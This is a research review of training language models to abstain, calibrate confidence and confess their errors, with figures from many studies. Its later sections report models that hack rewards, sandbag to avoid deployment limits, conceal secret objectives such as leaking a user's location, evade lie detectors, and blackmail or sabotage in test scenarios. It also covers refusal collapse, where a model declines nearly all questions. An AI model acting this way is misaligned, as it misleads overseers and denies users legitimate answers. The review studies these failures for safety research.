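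The contest team kept the same scoring rule throughout, so the final stage trained the model on the score that mattered, with a threshold of 50%. Reward schedules, by contrast, move the threshold, which depends on the length of the reasoning in Auto-CEI, the group size in *KARL*, and the courage setting in AWA-RL. None of these settings corresponds to a stated penalty for a wrong answer, so a developer has to find a suitable level of caution by trial and error.

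Scheduling questions requires knowing in advance which ones are hard or unanswerable. The contest team used a stronger model's results, which don't always match what a weaker model knows. Li created unsolvable problems by withholding information, which is reliable but teaches only one reason to abstain. *KARL* and *TIAR* estimate difficulty from the model's own rollouts during training, with no extra computation.

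### Little use of middling difficulty

Most automatic curricula keep the model on questions it solves about half the time, but none of these do. RLAAR waits until the model performs nearly as well as it does on complete problems. *TIAR* makes no correction at a pass rate of 50% and has its greatest effect on questions the model always or never gets right.

The search-agent study used a filter that is the closest thing to a difficulty band. Before training, the team removed questions that the model always or never answered correctly in a trial, because a group of answers that are all right or all wrong produces no update under an ordinary reward. This reasoning no longer holds once refusing earns a reward, because a group that mixes wrong answers and refusals does produce an update. Questions the model never gets right are also the clearest cases for refusing. The study did not test whether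 the filter made training less effective.

*KARL* includes the only direct test of question difficulty. It trains the same Llama model on question sets with different average pass rates, measured before training.

| Average pass rate of the training questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 43.0% | 18.4% | 38.6% |
| About 40% (the standard set) | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |
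| About 90% | 48.5% | 51.0% | 0.5% |

The hard set worked about as well as the medium one. With the easy set, nearly every group contained a correct answer, so the reward almost always penalised abstaining and the model stopped abstaining. The solve rates are averages over whole sets, so a set with an average of 40% can still contain many questions that the model always or never solves. Keeping only questions with solve rates between 25% and 75% would exclude both kinds, but nobody has yet tested this with a reward for abstaining.

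## Do methods without a curriculum do as well?

So far, simpler methods have trained models to abstain about as well as curricula have. Developers can train a model to state its confidence and apply the answering threshold only afterwards, change the quantity that training maximises, or use a modest fixed penalty for errors. Few studies compare these methods directly with a reward schedule, and those that do show no clear advantage for the schedule.

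### Rewarding honest confidence

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer every question and then state a confidence q between 0 and 1. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), gives 1 point for a right answer and subtracts the Brier penalty, so a right answer scores 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one scores −q². At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 0.99 and a wrong one scores −0.81.

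If the answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward works out as

p² − (q − p)².

The second term is smallest when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The average reward is then p², which is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right.

The Brier penalty alone would not have this second property, because a model can avoid the penalty entirely by writing nonsense and giving it 0% confidence. The table shows the average reward for a model that always states its true chance of being right.

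| Chance of being right | Brier penalty alone | RLCR | Correctness counted double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | −0.09 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 1.71 |

With the Brier penalty alone, an honest attempt at a problem the model solves 30% of the time loses 0.21 points on average, while a nonsense answer loses nothing. When the model's success rate on a problem is below 50%, getting worse at it raises the score. The point awarded for a correct answer removes this incentive.

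A logarithmic penalty would bring the problem back because it has no upper limit. If a right answer with stated confidence q earned 1 + ln q and a wrong one earned ln(1 − q), nonsense would score higher on average than an honest attempt whenever the chance of being right was below about 65%. Damani and colleagues show that their result extends to other proper scoring rules only if the penalties are bounded.

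### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They trained the comparison models with the usual right-or-wrong reward, and gave one of them a separate classifier to estimate its confidence.

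In the table, calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, with answers grouped into ten confidence bands. Discrimination is the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin flip.

| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | Discrimination | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on those |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
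| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, with a classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA and lost one point of accuracy, but much of the improvement in calibration came from lowering confidence on all answers. The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward got 37% of questions wrong and had a calibration error of 0.37, which is what we would expect if it always claimed to be certain. Its average Brier penalty was also 0.37. An RLCR model that said "62%" every time would have a penalty of about 0.24, and the real one had 0.21. A model could therefore get most of the improvement without telling right answers from wrong ones, like people who learn to adjust how they use a confidence scale.

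Calibration depended more on the reward than on the prompt. Asking the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was still only 0.09 when it was prompted to skip that analysis, and its responses were then less than half as long.

RLCR's results on mathematics were less impressive. It cut calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10, but the classifier was equally well calibrated and had better discrimination (0.78 compared with 0.67). RLCR matched the classifier's discrimination when the model first imitated 500 examples of uncertainty analysis, but the model's accuracy on unrelated tests then fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

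### Applying the threshold only in use

RLCR closely resembles the fix that Che and colleagues propose for refusal collapse, in which the model answers every question during training and a confidence threshold is applied only afterwards. Because the model never refuses during training, the average gradient on its stated confidence q is 2(p − q), where p is the probability that its answer is correct. This gradient is zero only when the stated confidence is correct. Applying the threshold after training also lets one model use different thresholds for different settings, such as a pub quiz and a pharmacy.

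They recommend giving correctness more weight than RLCR does. If a right answer earns α points before the Brier penalty and the model states confidence q, a small increase in its chance of being right raises the average reward by α − 1 + 2q times that increase. RLCR sets α = 1, so the multiplier is 2q. With a reward of one point for a right answer and no Brier penalty, the multiplier would be 1. Under RLCR, a model that states 5% confidence on a hard problem therefore has a tenth of that incentive to get better at it, and one that states 0% has none. With α = 2, the multiplier never falls below 1.

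Che and colleagues tried α = 2 on the mix of trivia questions that had made their models refuse almost everything. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, coverage rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy from 43% to 69%. A single run with the 7-billion-parameter version ended at 98% coverage and 94% accuracy. These are good results for a training mix chosen to cause problems. But the researchers used a small trained component to read the model's confidence from its internal state, so they did not test whether the model could report its confidence in words.

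The reward also has to cover the whole confidence scale, including answers below the threshold, which users would never see. When Che and colleagues stopped correcting confidence below the threshold in a simulation, the learned confidence drifted up to the threshold and the final decisions were no better or slightly worse.

### Confidence or commitment?

A model's stated confidence may reflect its commitment to an answer more than its chance of being right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked models to answer questions and rate their confidence. The models then saw their answers again and chose whether to show each one to a user or reply "I don't know". They did not know about this choice when they rated their confidence.

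Kumaran measured how well each confidence signal predicted correctness and how well it predicted the later choice, using the same 0.5-to-1 scale as for discrimination. Across four models without extended reasoning and two sets of multiple-choice questions, ratings out of 100 predicted the choice better than they predicted correctness, typically by 0.20. For the probabilities that the models assigned to the answer options, the typical difference was only 0.02. Those probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than the ratings did, at 0.62 to 0.80 compared with 0.51 to 0.68. In four reasoning models, stated confidence also predicted the choice better than it predicted correctness.

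Part of this has an innocent explanation. If a model withholds every answer below some level of confidence, its confidence will predict very well whether it answers, even if that confidence is only a noisy estimate of correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that the option probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted whether the model answered but was nearly useless for predicting correctness. When one of these models says "I'm 90% sure", it may therefore mean something closer to "I'd stand by this answer".

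This is a serious problem for anyone who applies a threshold to an ordinary model's confidence. It is less clearly a problem for RLCR, because Kumaran studied general-purpose models and RLCR's reward ties confidence to correctness. Discrimination on HotpotQA rose from 0.50 to 0.69, which suggests that training helps, though many wrong answers still have high confidence at 0.69.

A model's word probabilities are not always a good substitute either. In Damani and colleagues' experiments, the average probability of the words in the answer had a discrimination of 0.72 on HotpotQA but only 0.52 on mathematics, where RLCR's stated confidence reached 0.67. A reasoning model has usually settled on its final answer before writing it, so the words are highly probable whether or not the answer is right.

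### A different objective

GracefulRL, the method in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, still lets the model abstain during training but changes the training objective. A right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and a fallback such as abstaining earns a value c between the two. This is the usual error penalty on a different scale, and c is the confidence above which answering earns more on average than the fallback. For instance, c = 0.8 corresponds to an error penalty of λ = 4.

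Ordinary training maximises the average reward, which is P(right) + c × P(abstain). GracefulRL instead maximises

(1 − c) × ln P(right) + c × ln(1 − P(wrong)).

Because of the logarithm, raising the chance of a right answer from 1% to 2% counts as much as raising it from 40% to 80%. Right answers therefore keep influencing the model's training as they become rare, which is when ordinary training becomes less effective.

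The table covers an example group of 32 rollouts at c = 0.8, with one right answer, one wrong answer and 30 abstentions. It shows how much credit each answer gets compared with an abstention, leaving out a small smoothing term.

| Answer | Ordinary training | GracefulRL |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Wrong | −0.80 | −0.03 |

In ordinary training, the wrong answer counts four times as much as the right one, so the group of rollouts pushes the model further towards refusing everything. GracefulRL reduces the penalty for a wrong answer when nearly all the other rollouts avoid errors, so the same group pushes the model to answer more.

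The drawback is that the model still guesses sometimes. If its accuracy p on a question stays fixed and is below c, the objective is highest when the model answers with probability (1 − c)/(1 − p). For example, if c = 0.8 and the model gets a question right half the time, the objective is highest when it answers in 40% of attempts, although always abstaining would be best under the scoring rule. A model trained with the practical algorithm guesses less than this on questions it almost never solves, because a group of attempts with no right answer can only push it towards abstaining.

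### GracefulRL on mathematics and Minesweeper

The researchers trained two small Qwen3 models on mathematics at five values of c at once. Each value had its own sentence in the prompt, ranging from an instruction to always attempt an answer (c = 0) to an instruction to avoid guessing (c = 0.8). On AIME problems, switching the larger model from c = 0 to c = 0.8 reduced wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9%, while right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

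That is an excellent trade-off, but the cautious model still guesses too much. At most 20.9% of its answers were right in the bold setting, so at most 17.8% were right in the cautious one. About a third of the answers it gave were therefore wrong, although c = 0.8 allows at most a fifth. At λ = 4 it would lose about 18 points per 100 problems, while it would lose none by refusing every problem. AIME is hard for a model of this size, which may explain some of the shortfall, but the objective also allows some guessing, which probably contributes.

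The model's caution carried over to AbstentionBench, where its average F1 score rose from 0.472 at c = 0.2 to 0.677 at c = 0.8. A general-purpose Qwen3 model of the same size scored 0.590. But 44.7% of the test questions were unanswerable, so a model that abstained on everything would score about 0.62 on the pooled questions. The evidence of selective abstention outside mathematics is therefore modest. The benchmark is somewhat unfair to GracefulRL, though, because it counts abstaining on an answerable question as an error even if the question is too hard for the model.

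In Minesweeper, the player reveals squares on a grid and loses if they hit a mine. Here the fallback was to reach the end of the game without hitting one, even if some safe squares remained hidden. The table shows results on 500 new boards.

| Method | Solved | Hit a mine or made an invalid move |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for the fallback | 67.4% | 17.0% |
| GracefulRL, c = 0.25 | 66.0% | 13.4% |
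| GracefulRL, c = 0.5 | 77.4% | 6.0% |
| GracefulRL, c = 0.75 | 73.6% | 5.6% |
| Ordinary training, c = 0.5 | 0% | 0% |

At c = 0.5, the model made fewer errors and solved more boards. The researchers suggest that safe play led to positions that were easier to finish. Without a reward for the fallback, errors came mostly late in the game, when only a risky move could still earn anything. Ordinary training with the same fallback reward produced a model that never solved a board. Stated confidence is hard to use in a game like this because the player must decide at every move whether to take a risk, and one confidence figure for a final answer comes too late.

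### Confidence compared with abstention

Two studies found that training models directly to abstain worked better than applying a threshold to confidence from RLCR. GracefulRL gave more right answers for a given share of wrong ones at both model sizes. On MATH, the fixed-penalty training used by Mohamadi and colleagues matched RLCR-style training when the scoring didn't deduct points for errors and scored higher when it did, especially when the deductions were large.

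The GracefulRL comparison may understate how well training with stated confidence can work. The larger RLCR model's accuracy on AIME peaked around update 400 and then fell while its Brier penalty kept improving, and the smaller model only stated confidences of 0%, 10% or 20%. At a stated confidence of 10%, RLCR gives a fifth of the usual extra reward for a correct answer, so these results look like the weakness that Che and colleagues identified. The study set Che and colleagues' weight, α, to 1 and did not try a larger value.

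### A reward schedule put to the test

The GracefulRL study also includes a direct comparison with a simple reward schedule. It began with a maze in which an agent could try to reach a distant goal or go to a nearby safe square. Hitting a wall or running out of time counted as an error. With ordinary training, the result depended almost entirely on the reward for the safe square:

- At 0.1, the agent stopped using the square and made many errors.
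- At 0.2, close to its initial success rate, it still reached some goals but soon stopped improving.
- At 0.3 or more, it went to the square every time.

The researchers therefore set the reward for retreating to a fixed fraction of the agent's current success rate, so it rose as the agent improved. This worked better than a constant reward, but GracefulRL reached the goal more often and with fewer errors across three repeated runs.

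The schedule failed on mathematics. The smaller model's abstention rate fell below 0.5% of attempts by about update 260 and never recovered. The larger model's rate first rose to about 30%, then fell below 0.5% around update 850, and the model ended with wrong answers on about 57% of attempts.

The shared gate that Che and colleagues describe is a likely reason. The schedule always set the reward for abstaining below the model's average reward for answering. Answering everything therefore earned more than refusing everything at every stage of training, and the general tendency to answer kept growing. The schedule prevented refusal collapse by encouraging the opposite failure, in which the model answers everything.

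This is evidence against one crude schedule, and Auto-CEI and *KARL* work differently. GracefulRL can also collapse. In the maze at c = 0.8, it ended up always choosing the safe square with groups of 16 or 32 rollouts, and kept some success only with groups of 64. The logarithm can amplify a rare success only if the group contains one.

### Fixed rewards can be enough

The simplest alternative to a curriculum is a constant penalty for wrong answers, which *TruthRL* sets at 1. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with access to search results, answered 18.8% of questions wrongly when trained with this penalty, compared with 47.7% when trained with a right-or-wrong reward, averaged over four sets of factual questions. Right answers also fell, from 52.2% to 44.4%.

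The model learned more than a general habit of refusing. On school maths problems, which were not in its training, it refused 2.7% and got 84.6% right. A model trained on fixed "I don't know" labels with R-Tuning, the method Auto-CEI starts from, refused 91.3% of the same problems.

*TruthRL* also tested whether it helps to know in advance which questions are too hard for the model. The researchers sampled 256 answers to each training question and marked the question as beyond the model's knowledge if all were wrong. Rewarding abstention on those questions lowered the average score (right answers minus wrong ones) from 25.6 to 23.2. The researchers suggest that the labels went out of date as the model improved. A curriculum that ranks questions once, before training, could go out of date in the same way.

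Mohamadi and colleagues call their version Reinforced Hesitation. On MATH, a penalty of 1 reduced wrong answers from 11.4% to 6.3% and lowered right answers by only one point. Before this training, each model learned the answer format through a short period of ordinary reinforcement learning. This period resembles the answer-first stage in *KARL* and may have made abstention training more stable.

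They also tried to train a single model to handle every penalty by choosing λ at random for each question and stating it in the prompt. Its abstention rate varied by only 8 points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points across separately trained models. A constant penalty equal to the average, 3.6, worked slightly better. Changing the reward from question to question seems to have acted partly as noise. GracefulRL's single model responded far more strongly to its prompts, so the limitation may come from the objective.

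### Partial answers and separate checks

A model can also abstain on part of a response. Franzmeyer, Sravankumar and colleagues (2026), in *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)*, split a model's responses into single facts or reasoning steps and checked each against the truth. They deleted the wrong parts or replaced them with "Unsure from Here", and fine-tuned the model on the result. For a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, the share of correct statements rose from 51% to 87% across biographies, mathematics, coding and medicine. Its responses kept 53% of the completeness that ordinary fine-tuning achieved.

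For long answers this is more useful than a refusal, because the reader keeps the reliable parts. But someone has to check every fragment of the training responses, which is much harder than checking answers against a key.

Another option is to leave the model unchanged and add a check on its answers. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared two such checks on Qwen3-14B. One prompted the original model to judge whether its answer was true, then adjusted the resulting probability to match past results. The other was a small add-on trained on 8,000 graded answers to recognise correct ones. Both withheld answers whose estimated chance of being correct was below 65% or 85%, depending on the threshold used.

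On TriviaQA, the trained add-on raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the share of answers that were wrong from 23.0% to 14.5%. The model therefore gave more of the right answers it already knew, up from about 16% of all questions to 26%, while wrong answers stayed at about 4.5%.

It transferred poorly to NQ-Open, a different set of factual questions, where it beat the simpler check but scored worse than withholding every answer. Terven and colleagues also trained the model itself with reinforcement learning and found no consistent improvement. Those runs used only 504 questions and 252 updates, so they are weak evidence about what longer training could achieve.

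### Comparing the trade-offs

The methods differ mainly in how many right answers they lose to avoid wrong ones. The next table compares each abstention method with similar training that did not reward abstaining. Its last column is also the break-even error penalty, above which training a model to abstain is worthwhile. The AIME row assumes that the model answered every problem in its least cautious setting.

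| Method and test | Right, without and with | Wrong, without and with | Coverage with | Right answers lost per wrong answer avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GracefulRL, AIME, c = 0.8 | 20.9%, 17.8% | 79.1%, 8.9% | 27% | 0.04 |
| Reinforced Hesitation, MATH, λ = 1 | 88.6%, 87.6% | 11.4%, 6.3% | 94% | 0.2 |
| *TruthRL*, four factual sets | 52.2%, 44.4% | 47.7%, 18.8% | 63% | 0.3 |
| Reinforced Hesitation, MATH, λ = 10 | 88.6%, 62.9% | 11.4%, 2.8% | 66% | 3.0 |

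These rows show that a fixed objective can remove half or more of a model's errors while sacrificing little else. Large penalties sacrifice more, as they should. The rows can't be used to rank the methods, because avoiding errors without much sacrifice is much easier for a model that gets 79% of problems wrong.

The curricula in *Auto-CEI* and *KARL* recovered correct answers from models that abstained too often. If a developer's fixed reward already produces a model that answers a reasonable share of questions, a curriculum has fewer correct answers to recover. *KARL* had no consistent advantage over the fixed reward in *TruthRL*.

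### What a curriculum could still add

The main comparisons in the RLCR, GracefulRL and Reinforced Hesitation studies do not include Auto-CEI or *KARL*, so the case for a curriculum depends on what the fixed methods cannot do.

A curriculum might help when penalties are high. Reinforced Hesitation ended in universal refusal on logic puzzles at λ = 20, and GracefulRL worked at c = 0.8 in the maze only with large groups. A schedule could start with a small penalty and raise it only when the model is accurate enough that answering still wouldn't lose points overall. To test this, the same model could be trained twice for the same time, once with λ = 20 throughout and once with a penalty that rises to 20. If the two runs ended with similar coverage and errors, or if mandatory confidence reports did better than both, there would be little reason to schedule the penalty.

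The other gap is that none of these methods had to wait for a rare behaviour to appear by chance. Mohamadi and colleagues permitted "I don't know" in every prompt, the maze agent had already practised going to the safe square, and RLCR requires a confidence figure after every answer. A developer who can invite or require the behaviour in this way does not need a curriculum to produce it. The curriculum's remaining use is to select questions that teach the model when the behaviour is appropriate.

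## Can a curriculum reach behaviours that are hard to check, such as reporting one's own errors?

A developer can ask a model to report its own errors after every task, so this behaviour need not be rare. But the report is hard to grade, because the grader may not know about a shortcut the model concealed. Researchers have therefore trained models to be honest in cases that can be checked, then tested whether the models are honest in very different cases. The honesty sometimes generalises surprisingly well and sometimes hardly at all. None of these experiments tests whether a curriculum would help.

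### What the grader cannot see

Suppose a coding model cheats on 20 of 100 tasks, reports 8 of those cases and conceals the other 12. The grader finds 4 of the concealed ones. That makes 12 known cases, 8 of them reported, so the measured reporting rate is 67% when the true rate is 40%. If the model gets better at concealment and the grader finds none, the measured rate rises to 100% while the true rate stays at 40%. An automatic curriculum based on the measured rate would then treat honest reporting as mastered and move on.

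These grading errors favour concealment, whereas random errors blur the differences between tasks. A better lie detector would reduce them, and Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tried to train one in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. Because a lie has to contradict what the speaker believes, they first asked each model a question neutrally to record its belief, then asked again under pressure and looked for contradictions. When GPT-5 reviewed the labels with full information about each case, about a quarter of them changed.

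Before training, Gemma-3 models ranked a lie as more suspicious than a truthful response about 60% of the time, where 50% is chance. Training on half of the lie types raised this to 95% for those types but only 70–75% for the others. Detectors trained on other lies were almost useless against sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, scored 98–99% without this training, so a strong model may be a good grader for these kinds of lies.

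Those lies came mostly from prompts that visibly pressured the model. *Did you lie?* (2026) tested detectors on 31 models told to lie and found that the detectors worked better on more capable models. They did much worse on 13 models that had learned to lie through training, a case closer to what an overseer would worry about.

Using a detector to assign reward adds another risk, because the model may learn to evade the detector. In *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), the research group FAR.AI found that training against a lie detector reduced deception under certain conditions, including when the detector caught a large share of lies and the model was strongly penalised for drifting from the original.

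### Building the answer into the task

Developers can avoid some of this by building tasks where they already know what an honest response should mention. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) did this for missing information in *Abstain-R1*. One of their problems defines a number x and asks for x² + y without defining y. The model should answer "I don't know" and explain that y is missing.

Qwen2.5-3B trained on a fixed mix of questions, about 30% of them unanswerable. On those, "I don't know" earned 0.3 points, and correctly explaining why the question couldn't be answered earned another 0.7. A small verifier model decided whether the explanation matched a reference written in advance. On answerable questions, a right answer earned 1 point and "I don't know" lost 1. Before this reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-3B was trained to imitate demonstrations of both answering and saying "I don't know" with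 an explanation.

| Training | Refused unanswerable questions | Also named what was missing | Right on answerable questions | Refused answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4% | 0.6% | 48.8% | 18.8% |
| None, five examples in the prompt | 59.2% | 44.4% | 50.4% | 23.2% |
| Demonstrations only | 51.9% | 37.0% | 55.4% | 17.3% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 65.1% | 8.5% | 53.3% | 12.5% |
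| Both, no reward for naming the gap | 64.5% | 50.2% | 55.9% | 17.2% |
| Both, full reward | 68.1% | 55.1% | 57.2% | 20.4% |

With reinforcement learning alone, the model learned to refuse but hardly ever explained why, presumably because useful explanations were too rare at first for the reward to reinforce. The reward for naming the gap raised the result it was meant to improve by only about 5 points. Putting five examples in the prompt, without any training, produced four fifths of the total gain.

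The penalty for refusing answerable questions mattered more. Without it, the model refused 36.2% of them. On Abstain-QA, a benchmark not used in training, refusals of unanswerable questions rose by only 10 points, compared with 59 on the test above. GracefulRL's caution also carried over only modestly to AbstentionBench.

This approach works when someone can write down the missing fact beforehand, but nobody can write a reference confession for a shortcut the developer has not thought of.

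### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that needs no reference answer. After the model responds to a user, a system message prompts it to write a report that lists the instructions the response should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the report for honesty. That score doesn't affect the reward for the original response, so a model that cheated on a test keeps the reward it gained by cheating and gets more for admitting it.

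A curriculum might teach a model to report its own errors because admitting an error can be easier than hiding it. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding problem that the model can solve 10% of the time, while a trick fools the grader 50% of the time, so cheating earns more reward. But the model can easily show how it cheated, and the judge can easily check the confession. If the judge accepts honest confessions more often than false denials, honesty earns more reward in the report.

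That condition is most likely to fail for subtle misconduct. Suppose a denial has a 99% chance of being accepted because the judge would almost never spot the trick, while an honest explanation has a 95% chance because the trick is hard to explain. Training would then slightly favour concealment. The incentive to admit cheating is therefore strong when the cheating is blatant but weak when overseers could not have found it themselves.

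OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model misbehaved and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, so it does not show how often the model confessed after misbehaving. For example, if the model had misbehaved in 10% of cases, it would have failed to confess in 44% of those.

DeepLearning.AI's summary of the research, *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, gives more detail. The model confessed to at least half of its misbehaviour in 11 of 12 evaluations. On five tests of hallucination, it hallucinated and admitted it in 39.2% of cases, and hallucinated without admitting it in 2.9%. It therefore admitted about 93% of its hallucinations. It also confessed to hallucinations that had not happened in 11% of cases, so more than a fifth of its confessions were false alarms. (The published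 shares add up to only 95.3%, so these rates are approximate.)

Training helped more with some kinds of misbehaviour than with others. Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a later, somewhat improved training run. When the model had misbehaved, it became more likely to say outright that it had broken an instruction, instead of saying it was unsure. Results on sandbagging appeared to get worse. The model often admitted giving wrong answers but left out the most important part for an overseer, that it did so to stay below a score that would have stopped its deployment.

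### Honest or just thorough?

In the most encouraging experiment, the model had to alternate between sentences of 12 and 18 words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to fool the judge by putting "(12)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge got worse at noticing violations. The same judge also scored the model's confessions, but these became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly every violation.

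A grader that is too weak to judge the work can still be good enough to judge an admission of error. That matters a lot for oversight, but a word-counting error is easy to verify once someone points it out. There was also no matching run without the confession reward, so it is unclear how much of the improvement the reward caused.

It is also unclear whether confession training made the model more honest. OpenAI found that nearly all missed confessions came from confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or a mistake the model had not noticed. The evaluations were chosen to provoke misbehaviour, not false confessions, and the model seems to have confessed fairly well before training. It may mostly have learned to write more thorough reports, which is useful but gives little evidence about how a model with a reason to hide something would behave.

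The judge needs no answer key to score confessions, so developers can add confessions to all their ordinary training tasks. But a curriculum that used the judge's scores to choose those tasks would miss the violations the judge misses. If neither the model nor the judge detects a violation, the report appears honest, and its score gives no reason to select that task again. Barak and colleagues also note that a model may answer the report's questions honestly without mentioning something those questions don't cover.

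### From wrong answers to hidden objectives

Li, Phuong and Tan (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, tested whether training a model to be honest about simple errors would also make it honest about things it deliberately conceals. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations built from 385 school-level questions. The model answers correctly in half of the conversations and incorrectly in the other half. The user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model tells the truth.

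The test was very different from this. The model worked through tasks of 20 to 150 turns. Its instructions included a secret objective, such as sharing a user's location with an outside address while planning a day trip, and a requirement to keep that objective confidential. Afterwards, an interrogator asked the model to choose between two statements, one admitting to hidden goals and one denying them.

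The original GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden objective. The fine-tuned model nearly always admitted to having one, with an F1 score of 0.98, and falsely admitted to one in at most 1% of the control runs. When questioned further, it revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, compared with none from the original model. Fine-tuning did not change how likely the model was to carry out the hidden objective.

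In this experiment, the model trains only on simple errors with a known answer and is then tested on complex deception. This resembles an easy-to-hard curriculum, but no rule chooses the next task or responds to the model's progress. A curriculum would go on to train on harder cases, and this experiment can't show whether that would add anything.

There are two reasons for caution about the result. First, admitting the objective meant disobeying an instruction to conceal it, and the training made the model less obedient to system instructions in general. When these conflicted with a user's request, compliance fell from 72% to 61%. Li and colleagues think this drop in obedience contributed to the result but was probably not the main cause. Second, the objectives came from a prompt, and a model that had acquired an objective through training might not be able to describe it.

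### Which errors should a model practise admitting?

The admissions carried over only when training also taught the model to give the wrong answers. When Li and colleagues trained it on the admissions alone, with the wrong answers already supplied in the conversation, it revealed no details of its hidden objectives on any task.

One likely reason is that there was little dishonesty to correct. Training the model to give false answers, without the admissions, reduced its accuracy in judging those answers from 99% to 72%. A model that is already honest 99% of the time on a set of questions has little to learn from being trained to be honest on them. An honesty curriculum may therefore need situations in which the model is sometimes dishonest, and finding them requires measuring honesty rather than accuracy.

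Another experiment shows why the two measures can conflict. Li and colleagues chose very hard questions that the model always got wrong, usually with the same answer. When they trained it to call that answer false, in line with the answer key, most of the transfer disappeared. When they trained it to call the answer true, which contradicted the key but matched what the model apparently believed, much of the transfer returned. A grader for honesty therefore has to compare a report with the model's beliefs, even on factual questions.

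The model's own mistakes are an obvious source of suitable errors. Chaurasia, Tan and Li, in *Off policy honesty training generalizes better than on*, tried this with questions that GPT-4.1 answered correctly 40–80% of the time, close to the range that many automatic curricula target. One version used the model's own wrong answers, while another used the same questions with wrong answers the model never gave.

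Training on supplied errors worked far better than training on the model's own mistakes. The researchers then instructed each model to defend an answer and conceal any mistake, and measured how much more often it confessed when the answer was wrong than when it was right. The difference was 48 percentage points after training on supplied errors, but 5 points after training on the model's own mistakes, no better than in the original model.

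But training on supplied errors also made the model less accurate. It wrongly answered 48% of factual questions that GPT-4.1 normally gets right, compared with 11% for the model trained on its own mistakes and 43% for the original recipe. Nobody would release such a model to the public, but a developer could keep a separate copy for questioning. Li and colleagues found that such a copy could still detect hidden objectives in GPT-4.1's transcripts, though it recovered fewer details and was easier to mislead with an innocent cover story.

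Chaurasia and colleagues found that mistakes the model rarely made transferred no better than ones it made most of the time. This counts against the simple explanation that people and models have nothing to confess when they believe their mistakes. The cause remains unclear, and nearly all of this evidence comes from one model and one random seed. For now, the evidence suggests that selecting questions by middling accuracy is not enough to find errors worth confessing.

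### How far does good behaviour spread?

Training close to a test can fix the test result without fixing the wider problem. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional scenarios in which Anthropic's Claude could blackmail someone or sabotage work to achieve a goal. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the model behaved well reduced its rate of misconduct from 22% to 15%. Using responses that explained the ethical reasons for behaving well reduced it to about 3%.

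Training on these near-copies of the test did not reduce misconduct on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider this risky because the test becomes a worse measure of the model, while the model has changed little. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas, worked as well on the original test and better on a broader assessment. These experiments concern misconduct in general, but developers would face the same problem if they judged an honesty curriculum by the kind of task it trained on.

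*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that training on documents about AI behaviour had less effect as the tests became less like the documents. OpenAI trained one model, about the size of its o4-mini, on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well, and another on the same number about systems that behave badly. Both then went through ordinary reasoning training. The first model gave better answers to multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, but the two scored about the same in realistic conversations. On tasks where the model acts on its own, neither differed clearly from a model that had seen no such documents. The documents mostly described fictional scenarios, so these results are weaker evidence about training that rewards a model for its own honest behaviour.

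The effects of rewarding behaviour directly have generalised further. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, added to training a small share of conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, humility about knowledge and openness to correction. The resulting model beat one trained with the same amount of computation on 44 of 53 other benchmarks, including tests of deception and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a grader). Training only on health conversations also improved behaviour outside health. These results are good, but every benchmark tests for a form of misbehaviour its designers already knew about.

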